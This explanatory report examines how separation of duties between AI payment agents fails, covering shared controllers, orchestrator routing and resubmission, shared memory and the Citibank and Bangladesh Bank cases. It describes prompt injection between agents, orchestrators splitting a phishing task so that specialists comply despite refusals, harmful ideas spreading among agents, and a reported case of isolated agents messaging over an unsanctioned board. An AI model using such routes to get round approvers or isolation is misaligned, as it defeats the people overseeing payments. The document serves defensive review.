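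| Developer who set up the agents | Owns the initiator's blueprint | Owns the approver's blueprint |
| Agent ID Administrators | Can add a credential to the blueprint | Can add a credential to the blueprint |
| Deployment pipeline | Installs the code and prompt | Installs the code and prompt |

The second blueprint removes the orchestrator's server from the approver's list, which is an improvement, but three names still appear on both agents' lists. The company can fix the developer's ownership in a few minutes. Fixing the pipeline takes more work but may not require a second one. The company could require a treasury employee to approve every change to the approver and a payables employee to approve every change to the initiator. No single developer could then alter both agents, although whoever administers the pipeline could remove the requirement.

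The administrators will probably stay on both lists, since every computer system has somebody who can repair it. The company can limit how many people hold the administrator role, grant it only for short periods, and send a record of each use to someone the administrators don't manage.

### Why one shared controller satisfies a two-signature rule

Adding another approver, as companies sometimes do in response to an overlap, doesn't help if the new approver has the same controller. A short derivation shows why, using the logic that *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) presented for networks of computers.

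The calculus deals with principals, which are the people, machines and programs that make requests. A request comes from A ∧ B when A and B both make it. A ⇒ B means that A speaks for B, so anyone who receives a request from A may treat it as a request from B. *Belief Semantics of Authorization Logic* (2013) gives the example of a printer that accepts jobs only from a print server. If the server declares that a user speaks for it, the printer will accept the user's jobs as the server's.

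Abadi and colleagues define A ⇒ B as A = A ∧ B. If A can already supply B's signature, having both signatures is equivalent to having A's alone.

Now let A be the initiator, B the approver, and O any person or program that can obtain both agents' tokens. The payment system treats whatever arrives with an agent's token as that agent's request, so O speaks for each of them:

O ⇒ A, which means O = O ∧ A

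O ⇒ B, which means O = O ∧ B

Add both agents' signatures to O's and simplify. The calculus allows regrouping, as ordinary addition does.

O ∧ (A ∧ B) = (O ∧ A) ∧ B = O ∧ B = O

The result is O = O ∧ (A ∧ B), which by definition means O ⇒ (A ∧ B). So O speaks for the initiator and the approver jointly. If the payment system makes a payment whenever A and B both request it, a request from O alone is enough.

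The same argument applies to any number of agents. If O speaks for each agent separately, it speaks for all of them together. A company could therefore require approvals from ten agents under one blueprint without requiring a second party.

The relation also passes along a chain. If a developer speaks for a blueprint because they can add credentials to it, and the blueprint speaks for both agents, then the developer speaks for both agents. The reviewer's lists therefore have to include indirect routes.

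O can make the drafting request as A and the release request as B, which is all the payment system requires. The conclusion therefore holds even though these requests are different messages, whereas cosigners in the calculus make the same one. O can pay as long as it can make each agent submit payment requests, even if it can do nothing else with their accounts.

The rule for A ∧ B tests only whether both signatures are present. Abadi and colleagues note that a request from A ∧ B doesn't imply that A and B made it "in concert". It also doesn't imply that they decided separately.

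The derivation applies exactly only to someone who holds the agents' tokens or can replace their code, because the agents then have no chance to refuse. An orchestrator that can only send instructions to the approver doesn't strictly speak for it, since the approver might reject the payment. The more reliably the approver follows instructions, the closer the orchestrator comes to speaking for it.

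### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Thieves have defeated approval by human operators in much the same way. In February 2016 they stole $81 million from the account that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They ordered the transfers over SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Fortune (2016) reported that a New York Fed executive said the Fed's staff had "acted properly", because the hackers had valid credentials to order the transfers.

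The Bangladesh Bank thieves could probably both create and approve the orders. The public evidence for this is strong but indirect. Dark Reading's *Malware At Root Of Bangladesh Bank Heist Lies To SWIFT Financial Platform* reports that the attackers first obtained the credentials Bangladesh Bank used to approve payments. Fortune (2016) reported in April that SWIFT had told its customers that intruders in a series of such attacks had obtained valid credentials for operators authorised to create and approve messages. SWIFT confirmed to reporters that the cases had this in common but would not discuss any particular customer, according to Out-Law News. These reports don't establish whether the bank had given the two powers to different employees.

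Swift later described the method in more detail. The attackers compromise the bank's computers, collect the operators' credentials there, send messages in the operators' names and then remove their traces. Dividing the duties among more operators doesn't stop a thief who controls an environment where all their credentials can be found. A shared blueprint creates the same weakness for two agents, except that an intruder in Entra would need only one credential, while the thieves had to collect several people's.

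The thieves also altered the SWIFT software on the bank's computers. A reviewer should therefore ask who can change or delete the records of each agent's actions, as well as who can act as the agent. If the same shared controller can do both, the records may not help much after a theft.

Out-Law News, citing The Guardian, reports that the thieves would have taken much more if they hadn't made a spelling mistake. An intermediary bank noticed the mistake and stopped a transfer to check it. That bank had its own staff and systems, so the thieves couldn't use the stolen credentials to control its decision.

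### Linking agents to a common controller

Companies already use identity-governance tools to review who has access to what, and these tools can identify accounts that belong to the same person. An accountant might have separate logins for the payment system, the purchasing system and administrative work. The tool typically starts from the personnel system, where each employee has a single record, and matches accounts to that record by employee number, email address or something similar. Staff settle the cases that don't match. The tool can then combine the accountant's permissions from all three accounts and report that the same person can both create a supplier and pay it.

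This doesn't carry over easily to agents, because an agent has no personnel record. A company could link each agent to its sponsor to help find the responsible manager. But a sponsor usually has no technical control, so agents with different sponsors could share a blueprint, while one sponsor's agents could run on separate systems under separate administrators.

Current tools can add agents to a company's directory. For example, Okta, which sells identity software, gives an AgentCore agent its own entry once a customer imports it. This makes the agent visible, but giving each agent its own entry does little to show whether their roles are really separated.

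Ping Identity, another vendor, has a connector that collects information about AgentCore agents. It reads the access policy attached to each running agent but doesn't scan the AWS account's roles and policies. It might therefore miss someone who controls both agents through an account-wide role, and a reviewer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that no one controls both.

To link agents properly, a tool would need to record who or what controls each agent instead of personal details. For each agent, it would record the parent blueprint or equivalent, where the credential is stored, the owners and administrators, the machine that runs the agent, the repository that holds its code and prompt, and the pipeline that deploys it. It would then trace each relationship backwards, from the agent to its blueprint, then to the blueprint's owner, then to whoever can reset that owner's password.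 Any person or program it reached from both agents would be a common controller, and the tool could apply the company's existing rules to that controller as if it were one employee with two accounts.

Some of this information is easy to get. Entra records the parent blueprint of every agent identity, so a company could begin by searching for pairs of agents that have conflicting duties and the same blueprint. The rest is spread across cloud accounts, code repositories and secret stores, often with different administrators, and no single tool is likely to read all of them. For one pair of payment agents, a reviewer can probably gather the information by hand in a few days. Keeping it accurate is harder, because a new owner, a copied credential or a change to the pipeline can put a name back on both lists without altering either agent's account.

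## Checking what the orchestrator decides for both agents

Suppose the company fixes every overlap the reviewer found. Treasury's server stores the approver's credential, different people own and deploy the two agents, and the orchestrator can't obtain the approver's token. The approver itself must now release the $48,000. But the orchestrator still assigns both agents their work, so it may get a bad payment released without impersonating the approver.

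*MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed security system for groups of agents, includes a formal model of what happens if an attacker corrupts the orchestrator. The attacker can replace the task, which changes the order of agent calls and the requests themselves, and can also replace the result. For a payment, this power amounts to six decisions:

- whether to call the approver
- which approver to call
- what to ask it
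- what information to send with the question
- how to read the answer
- what to do after a refusal

A reviewer can take one real payment and find out, for each decision, what made it and where the company would find a record.

### From draft to release

If the payment system requires the approver's release for every draft, the orchestrator can't move money by skipping the approver. But a company may want to exempt small payments. If payments under $5,000 need no second approval, the orchestrator can have the initiator split the $48,000 invoice into ten drafts of $4,800. The payment system's log will show ten ordinary payments and no entry for the missing approval. To catch this, the reviewer has to search for small payments to the same account and add them up.

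When there are several approvers, the choice between them matters. Treasury might run one agent for routine invoices and another that checks changed bank details against the supplier record, both with permission to release payments. If the orchestrator sends the forged invoice to the routine agent, the log shows a release by an authorised account, but not that a better-equipped approver was available.

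When the orchestrator is itself a model, a misleading label can affect this choice. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator could consult four other agents, one of which had a risky goal. In some tasks, labels told the orchestrator which agents belonged to its own model family. Orchestrators obtained the risky agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Certifying the labels as genuine didn't help. In tests with one orchestrator model, harmful outcomes became more common under all three software frameworks they tried, though only very slightly in one. A company with several approvers would do better to pick one by a fixed rule than to let a model choose from their descriptions.

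The orchestrator also decides what question the approver answers. It can ask whether the amount matches the purchase order without asking whether the bank account belongs to the supplier. The approver then correctly answers yes and releases the payment. Its log will show a sensible question and a correct answer, so the reviewer needs to compare that question with the one company policy requires when bank details change. Even if treasury keeps the approver's standing instructions on its own server, the orchestrator's message may still narrow the question.

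The orchestrator also chooses what the approver sees. It might leave out the letter announcing the new bank, or send only the initiator's summary, where the new account number looks like any other field. The approver's log can record only what arrived, so the reviewer needs the original email from the mail server to find out what the orchestrator withheld.

So far the approver has released drafts itself, so the orchestrator can't turn its refusal into a payment. In other designs the approver only returns an answer, and separate workflow software sends the release. Suppose the approver replies, "Approved once someone confirms the new account by telephone." Software that searches the reply for the word "approved" will release the payment immediately. The workflow also needs a rule for when the approver doesn't reply. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of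 workflows built with the automation tool n8n, describes an approval step with three outcomes: approved, rejected and timed out. If the company hasn't decided that a time-out means no, the person who builds the workflow will decide how to treat it.

In all these cases, the orchestrator's log may say only "approved". *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an entry doesn't identify what the approver looked at, which version of the policy applied, or which path the work took.

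Orchestrators can also overrule a clear answer. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, when another agent contradicted the risky one, orchestrators still acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across 16 combinations of model and framework. Some answers never reached the orchestrators, which saw a safer answer in 65.6% of tasks under one framework and only 20% under another, even when the framework had started every agent they asked for. These agents mostly gave advice the orchestrator could ignore, and a model scored the runs, so the figures don't apply directly to an approver that alone can release money. They are still a good reason to have the approver release the money itself instead of sending back text for the orchestrator to interpret.

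To reconstruct a payment, an investigator needs to know which component called which. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework for agents, represents these calls as a tree, because one call can lead to several others, and warns that flattening the tree into a sequence loses information a regulator needs. The payment system's log is such a sequence, listing a draft and then a release. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* recommends logging every workflow step with its inputs, outputs and errors, which would preserve the question and the documents the approver received. Since the orchestrator's administrators may be able to alter that log, treasury should keep its own copy of what the approver received and answered.

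### Resubmitting a refused payment

An orchestrator that can't change the approver's answer may still be able to ask for approval again. Many systems repeat reviews by design. In an evaluator-optimiser loop, one model produces work, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) recommends this pattern for building simulation models. Revision improves a simulation or a report, but it doesn't make a forged invoice genuine, and each round gives the approver another chance to approve it by mistake.

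Suppose the approver wrongly accepts a bad request with probability 0.05 on each call, and suppose the calls are independent. It then refuses with probability 0.95 each time, and the probability that it refuses ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The probability of at least one acceptance is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

An approver that stops 95% of bad requests on a single call lets through just under 10% of them if the orchestrator may submit each one twice, about 23% with five submissions, and about 40% with ten. If the orchestrator reuses the draft, the payment system's log contains only one draft and one release. The refusals appear only in the approver's records or the orchestrator's.

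If an approver's answers to a given request are independent, a refusal doesn't change the chance that the next answer is an approval. Jing found in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) that models vary when they judge the same case again, but that doesn't make their answers independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) assumes instead that each wrong answer has its own probability of fooling a verifier, which stays the same on every call. Some forgeries are then much more likely to pass than others, even though the average is 5%. At one extreme, 5% of forgeries always fool the approver and the rest never do, so submitting the same forgery ten times is no more likely to succeed than submitting it once. If one forgery in ten has a 50% chance of passing on each call and the others have none, 5% pass on the first submission and almost 10% pass at least once in ten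 submissions.

Iyengar gives a measured example of such a gap, though for a model solving problems rather than checking them. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve about 96% of them at least once in ten tries. The figure calculated from its measured success rate on each problem was 61%, because it almost never solved some of them.

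If the orchestrator sends an identical request each time, the total chance of acceptance over ten calls is at most 40% under this model, and probably lower in reality. But the orchestrator may change the request by rewording the explanation, dropping the letter that caused the objection, or supplying whatever the approver said was missing. The chance of acceptance could then rise with every round, and the total could exceed 40%. A company would have to measure this with its own approver.

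Programmers have met the same problem with automatic tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests that sometimes accepted faulty code. More attempts produced more correct programs but also more faulty ones that passed. When they took into account the harm of accepting a faulty program, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even if computing was free. If accepting a faulty program did more harm than accepting a correct one did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero. The company would lose far more by paying a forged $48,000 invoice than it saves by having an agent approve a genuine one, so it has little reason to allow many attempts.

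The remedy is to record the refusal where the orchestrator can't change it. The approver could record it directly in the payment system, which would then block the payment until a person outside the orchestrator's control reopened it. The company has to choose carefully what to block. If the block applies to the draft's number, the orchestrator can have the initiator create a new draft. An invoice number is almost as easy to change. A block on the new bank account is harder to get around, because the thief needs the money to reach a particular account.

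This will delay some genuine payments, for example when the approver refuses an invoice because it lacks a purchase order number. The company could allow one corrected submission before a person steps in, provided the approver sees its earlier refusal.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a more general version. The approver's decision goes into a ledger that only accepts additions, and a small program checks the ledger before it carries out the action. If only this program holds the credential for the action, an attacker who controls the orchestrator can prevent payments but can't forge an approval. The ledger can also record rejections, but none of the design's four conditions for carrying out an action prevents a new attempt after a rejection, so a company would need to add that rule. The evidence comes only from replaying 271,035 recorded decisions and edits from code review, translation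 and writing assistance. It shows that keeping the records is feasible, but not that they stop fraud in a live system.

### Thirteen arrangements of the same models

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that an approver that refuses bad requests when tested alone will also refuse them under an orchestrator. The researchers posed as a malicious user asking for something harmful, such as a phishing email, and counted how often the agents completed the task. They used 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 in programming and 44 on a desktop computer. They kept the requests the same and varied the agents' roles and tools, how the agents communicated, and what each could remember. None of the prompts contained safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's training.

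GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ran all 13 arrangements in all three environments. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that it completed.

| Arrangement | Browser | Programming | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, general plan | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, detailed plan | 5.0 | 23.1 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor, one step at a time | 3.0 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
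| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and three specialists | 27.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| The same four, each seeing its own past reasoning | 32.0 | 21.2 | 13.6 |
| The same four, with shared memory | 33.0 | 23.8 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists who delegate freely | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |
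| Free delegation, each seeing its own past reasoning | 11.0 | 19.4 | 15.9 |
| Free delegation, with shared memory | 8.0 | 15.0 | 18.2 |

In the browser, adding an orchestrator and four specialists raised the rate from 10% to 31%. But an orchestrator with a single executor lowered it to between 3% and 5%, so having an orchestrator doesn't explain the increase by itself. The difference probably comes from how the orchestrator divided the work. Each browser specialist could perform only certain kinds of action, such as clicking or filling in forms. It started fresh on every call and received only the orchestrator's latest instruction, unless the orchestrator pasted in more.

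In the transcript of the phishing task, GPT-4o refused to impersonate a vendor when working alone. But as an orchestrator, it told one specialist to fill in the address, then the subject, then the message, and told another to click "Send". Both complied. Their separate logs would record some typing and a click, and a reader would need the orchestrator's record to see that these added up to phishing.

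One of the programming transcripts is closer to a payment approval because it includes a reviewer. The user wanted code for flooding a network address with traffic. The orchestrator asked a review specialist whether the code was correct and complete. The specialist confirmed that it was, but nobody had asked whether the code should exist. Similarly, an approver that only checks an amount against a purchase order could pass a forged invoice.

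Stronger models completed far fewer harmful tasks. Hagag and colleagues tested five more models in the browser, where GPT-5.4 never completed more than 3% of the harmful tasks, GPT-5-mini never more than 5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 never more than 7%. Qwen3-VL rose from 9% alone to 40% with two specialists, and Llama 70B from 27% to 42%. GPT-5.4 was the only other model tested in programming, and it completed almost none of the harmful tasks there. On the desktop, it rose from 11.4% alone to 15.9% with an orchestrator and one executor, but that is two more tasks out of 44 and could easily be chance.

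Removing the orchestrator didn't reliably help. In browser tasks, specialist agents that delegated freely did better than those under an orchestrator, perhaps because each could see the whole goal. In programming tasks, the worst arrangement was a chain with no orchestrator, in which agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in turn. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this sequence made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification to the later agents.

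Hagag and colleagues compared three levels of memory in six combinations of environment and structure. More memory consistently improved results in one combination, worsened them in two and had no clear effect in three. With shared memory under an orchestrator in the browser, Llama 70B rose from 35% to 45%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 3% to 1%. Some of the changes are very small, such as the steady rise on the desktop under free delegation from 13.6% to 18.2%, or from six tasks to eight.

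No arrangement was safest everywhere, and ordinary performance tests didn't reveal the safety problems. GPT-4o completed slightly more of the harmless browser tasks with specialists than alone. The study therefore supports testing the approver in the arrangement where it will run. A company can't use these results to predict how many forged invoices will get through, because the users in the study asked openly for harmful things, whereas a forged invoice looks like normal business. Hagag and colleagues also didn't test approver agents, policy checks or instructions hidden in documents.

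### Model-driven and fixed orchestrators

A company can take most routing decisions away from a model by using a workflow engine, which follows steps written in advance. The workflow could send every draft to a named approver with the same question and the same set of documents, and stop if the approver refuses.

The argument for the fixed engine is that a model can't guarantee it will follow a rule. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model-driven orchestrator samples each decision from a range of likely outputs, so it may usually follow a rule such as "check before paying" but sometimes skip the check. Adding more rules may not help, because they compete for the model's attention. *Compiled AI* (2026) proposes having a model write the workflow once, as ordinary code, and then calling models only for narrow tasks with a fixed format. This should also leave fewer openings for prompt injection,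 since a hidden instruction can no longer reach a model that chooses the next step. Both papers promote their own designs, but their point about guarantees applies to any rule that a model is able to break.

Models can still influence a fixed workflow through the data they supply. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* describes an invoice workflow in which a model extracts the vendor and the amounts, and these values affect where the invoice goes next. If a model reads $48,000 as $4,800, a rule that exempts payments under $5,000 from approval will work as written and skip the approver. AWS recommends checking inputs inside the workflow, but a format check would pass $4,800 because it is a valid amount. To catch the error, the workflow would have to compare the amount with the purchase order.

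A fixed engine is still a single point of control, because the discretion the model had now belongs to whoever can edit the workflow. Changing one line could skip the approver for a certain supplier or treat a time-out as approval, and the change would affect every payment from then on. AWS lists granting permission to modify every workflow in an account as a common mistake. It advises companies to limit such permissions to particular workflows and to keep the definitions under version control. An investigator could then find out which version handled the $48,000 and who had last changed it. A model-driven orchestrator leaves no such explanation for its choices. The reviewer should treat anyone who can edit the workflow as able to steer both agents, even if that person can't obtain either agent's token.

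The engine's retry settings need a separate check. AWS warns against letting an agent repeat an operation too freely, and recommends low retry limits and a quarantine for failed work. These limits apply to steps that fail. An approver that refuses a request has completed its step successfully, so the engine may not count the refusal as a failure, and the workflow needs its own rule for refusals.

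*Faramesh* (2026), which proposes a control layer for agents, argues that no orchestrator can guarantee authorisation if agents call their tools directly, because nothing checks the action at the moment it happens. This applies whether the orchestrator is a fixed engine or a model. In the payment example, the action happens in the payment system, which could call the approver itself whenever a draft appears, send it the draft with a standard question, and record the answer. The initiator's orchestrator would then not control whether the approver runs, which approver is used, or whether a refusal stands, though it could still influence what the draft contains.

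## Checking which documents, messages and memory both agents read

Even if the payment system calls the approver directly, the approver may get its facts from the initiator or from the same email the initiator read. A false statement in either source can then pass both checks.

A reviewer can look for this in one real payment by working backwards from the approval:

1. List every fact the approver relied on.
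2. Find the record that gave the approver each fact.
3. Find out who or what wrote that record, and where the writer got the information. Repeat until the trail leaves the company's systems, for instance at a letter or a telephone call.
4. At each step, ask whether the initiator or the sender of the invoice could have written or changed the record.

For the second step, it helps to know where an agent's information can come from. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for attacks that spread between agents, defines an agent's message as m = π(I, P, M, T), where π is the model, I is the instruction from a user or another agent, P is the agent's role description, M is its memory, and T is its tools. A fact in the approver's answer therefore came through one of these four inputs, unless the model learned it in training or made it up.

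Suppose the approver relied on two claims, that the company owes $48,000 and that the new bank account belongs to the supplier. The initiator copied the amount from the invoice, which the sender wrote. The approver compared it with the amount on the purchase order, which an employee had entered in the purchasing system weeks earlier. If neither the sender nor the initiator can edit purchase orders, this comparison is an independent check of the amount.

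The account number also came from the invoice. The approver compared it with a note in shared memory recording that the supplier had changed banks. But the initiator wrote that note after reading the letter attached to the invoice, so both came from the invoice's sender. The approver's log will show two matching sources for the account number, although there is only one.

When the approver compares two records, anyone who could have influenced both can make them match, whether by writing or changing the records themselves or the records they came from. The sender could have influenced the invoice and the note, but not the purchase order. A match between the invoice and the note is therefore no evidence that the sender is honest.

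Copies need to be checked as carefully as originals, because an initiator that saves an email to a shared folder could have altered the copy. If the approver fetches the email from the mail server instead, the initiator probably couldn't have altered it. When nobody can establish who wrote a record, the cautious assumption is that the initiator did.

Agents may share more documents than the company intended. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) reports that when an agent changes a shared document, orchestration frameworks by default send the full new version to every agent that might need it. This finding comes from one independent researcher's inspection of the frameworks, so a reviewer should check the text that the approver received. Parakhin proposes that agents fetch a document only when they need it, which would reduce costs but wouldn't make the evidence more independent. An approver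 that fetches a forged letter from a shared store reads the same letter as the initiator.

### What the approver can catch from each source

The approver on the $48,000 payment could read only the initiator's summary, read the original email, or fetch the supplier's recorded bank details itself and compare them with the draft. The table shows which problems each option would give it enough information to catch, though it may still miss them.

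| Problem | Reads the summary | Reads the email | Fetches the supplier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator misreads the account number | No | Yes | Yes |
| Initiator's summary omits the change of bank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sender forged the letter about the new bank | No | Only if the forgery is visible | Yes |
| Thief has already changed the supplier record | No | No | No |
| Supplier never delivered the goods | No | No | No |

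An approver that reads only the summary can check it against company policy, and might notice that the amount exceeds a limit or that the initiator gave no purchase order number. But if the account number in the summary is wrong, the approver has nothing to compare it with.

Reading the email lets the approver catch the initiator's mistakes, which is useful because misread digits may well be more common than fraud. But both agents could misread the same blurred digit, especially if they run on the same model, and if the letter is forged, both will read the same forged account number.

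Fetching the supplier record is the only one of the three that exposes the forged letter, because the account number in the draft won't match the one on file. It will also stop the payment if the supplier really has changed banks. Somebody then has to call the supplier at a phone number the company already had, not one from the letter.

The value of the supplier record as a check depends on who can edit it. If a company lets the initiator update supplier records, the initiator could enter the forged account number there before drafting the payment, and the approver would find that the numbers match. The reviewer should look at when the bank details last changed and which login changed them. The approver also has to look up the record directly instead of relying on a result supplied by the orchestrator or the initiator.

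An independent check verifies only the fact it concerns. The supplier record can't show whether the goods arrived. To check that, the approver would need a delivery record from the employee at the loading dock, as in Clark and Wilson's purchasing example.

### Three approvers at Citibank

People who check each other's payments can also depend on the same faulty information. On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them almost $900 million of its own money by mistake. Judge Jesse Furman described how this happened in his 2021 opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

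Citibank administered the loan with software called Flexcube. The easiest way to make this interest payment, and perhaps the only way, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff then had to set three fields on the screen to direct the principal to an internal account so that it wouldn't leave the bank.

One employee entered the payment and set only one of the three required fields. A second employee checked the entry, and a senior manager approved it. The first two worked for a contractor in India, and the manager worked for Citibank in the United States. But all three people believed that one field was enough, even though the software's instructions correctly listed all three fields.

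Flexcube warned that funds would leave the bank, but it gave no amount. The staff expected some money to leave, so the warning didn't contradict what they believed. If the screen had shown the total about to go out, the manager could have compared it with the intended $7.8 million. A fourth approver who understood the fields the same way would have added very little.

For the payment agents, this means tracing rules as well as facts. Both prompts might contain the same wrong description of a field in the payment system, perhaps because a developer copied it from one to the other. The agents could then read the invoice correctly, fetch the right supplier record and still send the wrong payment. Someone should check such descriptions against the payment system's documentation or with a test payment.

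### Instructions that pass between agents

A document can mislead the agents with false facts, as a forged letter does, or with a prompt injection. An approver that reads the original email can catch more of the initiator's mistakes, but it is also directly exposed to any instruction hidden in the email. If it reads only the summary, the instruction reaches it only if the initiator passes it on, which agents sometimes do in experiments.

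In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested an orchestrator and five specialist agents that analysed companies' financial filings. One specialist checked results against regulations. They tried 14 attack routes with 50 texts each, and revised texts that failed in early rounds. They counted an attack as successful if it made the target agent do something outside its role.

Instructions in retrieved documents succeeded in 48% of attempts, and instructions that a compromised agent put in its output succeeded against the receiving agent in 36%. The success rate was 43% across all routes that used material from tools, including documents, and 31% across all routes that used messages between agents.

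These rates are probably higher than a company would see today. Paul and Nandy used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and for each route they reported the highest rate among the three. The rates also don't measure how often two agents miss the same problem. No route was aimed specifically at the agent that checked regulations, and the 48% is for the agent that retrieved the documents. Multiplying 48% by 36% wouldn't show how often one document misleads two agents in a row, because Paul and Nandy prepared separate texts for each route. A single document would have to mislead the first agent, and that agent's summary of it would then have to mislead the second.

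In the payment tests, the success rate of attacks through messages fell from 31% to 2.8% when agents cryptographically signed their messages and attached a record of each message's origin. The success rate of attacks through tool outputs stayed at 43%, because signing messages does not affect documents that arrive from outside.

Even the 2.8% figure is hard to apply to a misled initiator. Paul and Nandy argue that injected text can't forge a signature, which makes sense if an attacker inserts a message between two agents. But an initiator that has followed a hidden instruction still signs its summary with a genuine signature. To catch this, the approver would have to inspect the origin record and distrust anything that came from an email.

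Paul and Nandy also put a filter between agents to look for instructions inside data. It cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs to 9.5%, and all four of their defences together cut it to 4.6%. Attackers who adapted to the filter would probably do better, as they acknowledge. The filter would also miss the forged letter about the new bank, because the letter works without containing any instructions.

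A diagram of which agent can message which is a poor guide to how far an attack will spread. An and colleagues applied one existing attack to agents with the same connections but different role descriptions. The attack succeeded almost every time with some descriptions and mostly failed with others. Their full benchmark has 1,356 test cases covering six existing multi-agent systems, each with one malicious agent. Defences that had worked in simplified systems often failed in these, and some narrow defences created new weaknesses. The tasks were in mathematics, programming, science and medicine, and the models, including GPT-4o, were again old.

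In a more recent paper, *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt that made it promote an idea to the others. That agent could only send direct messages. After 30 turns, a model read each agent's memory file to see whether it had taken up the idea and was advocating it.

An idea about AI dominating humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and two of the three resistant models are Anthropic's, so an outside replication would be useful. A short warning in the agents' system prompts stopped almost all of the spread.

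Harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, spread more readily, even among models that resisted the harmful one. This matters for payments because a note that a supplier has changed banks doesn't look harmful. However, the experiment measured whether agents adopted a cause, not whether they believed a false fact, and the idea came from a system prompt rather than a document.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried a layout in which the first agent could reach the others only through one intermediary agent. The ideas spread much less, although they sometimes got through. Similarly, an approver that sees only the initiator's summary gets some protection from hidden instructions but has less evidence for checking the initiator's work. For the bank details, an approver can avoid much of this trade-off by comparing the draft with the supplier record and never opening the email.

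### How shared memory carries a mistake

In the coding experiment, agents wrote the ideas into memory files that persisted across conversations. Shared memory can also retain false bank account details, which may cause harm months later.

Suppose a thief posing as a supplier emails the company in March to announce a new bank account, without asking for money. The initiator records the account number in shared memory. In May, an invoice arrives with that number. The approver never reads emails, but it searches shared memory for the supplier, finds the note and sees that the numbers match. To the approver, the thief's claim looks like the company's own knowledge.

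An honest mistake can cause this. If the initiator misreads one digit of a genuine account number in March and saves the wrong number where both agents read it, both may rely on it in May.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents whose stored information affects later behaviour, and describes the basic failure as an untrusted observation becoming trusted state. Filtering the May invoice can't help, because the false entry is already in memory. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares the problem to a weakness in human memory. People confuse what they were told with what they saw, and a claim can keep influencing them after they forget that its source was unreliable.

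Losing the note's source causes much of the harm. If the note in May still recorded that it came from an unsolicited email, the approver could discount it. Ding and colleagues cite a study by Kwon, which found that keeping an outdated conclusion without its source was worse than having an empty memory, because the agent became confident and couldn't be corrected. The review by Ding and colleagues suggests that many systems lack the means to prevent this. Of the 435 works they examined, 153 dealt with the origin of stored information, 72 dealt with what authority it should have, and 27 offered a way to undo changes.

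### Tests of a governed memory service

Software can control who reads and writes shared memory and keep a record of where each entry came from. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested such a service, called MemClaw. They list four ways in which shared memory can fail, and each could affect the $48,000 payment:

- **Unauthorized leakage:** an agent reads entries outside its permitted scope. The approver might find the initiator's working notes, which the company meant to keep from it.
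- **Stale propagation:** an update doesn't reach every agent. The approver might use an account number that staff have already corrected.
- **Contradiction persistence:** conflicting entries remain available together. The approver might find both the old account and the new one, with no way to choose.
- **Provenance collapse:** nobody can trace an entry to its origin, as with the note from March.

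MemClaw did best at tracing entries. In a test of 50 chains of four entries, where each entry named the one it came from, it reconstructed every chain with the correct writers. But it relied on the writers to supply those links. If the initiator doesn't record that its note came from an emailed letter, MemClaw can show that the initiator wrote the note but not that a stranger was the source.

The leakage tests went less well. The service assigns agents to groups and gives each agent a trust level. An agent whose level should have confined it to its own group could read another group's entry by requesting it by identifier. The service had identified the agent, but the code that returned the entry checked only which customer the agent belonged to. After the researchers reported the problem, the operator fixed it, and all 36 such attempts failed the next day. Searches using a customer-wide key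 also returned entries from other groups in 72 of 164 attempts, even though the search named the agent's own group. In a separate test of how new entries spread, none of 80 searches from outside the group found a new entry.

Even if a company gives the initiator and the approver separate memory areas, the approver may still be able to read the initiator's notes. The reviewer should test this by using the approver's credential to try to retrieve the notes, both by identifier and by search. Access restrictions also cover only the channels that the company knows about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board.

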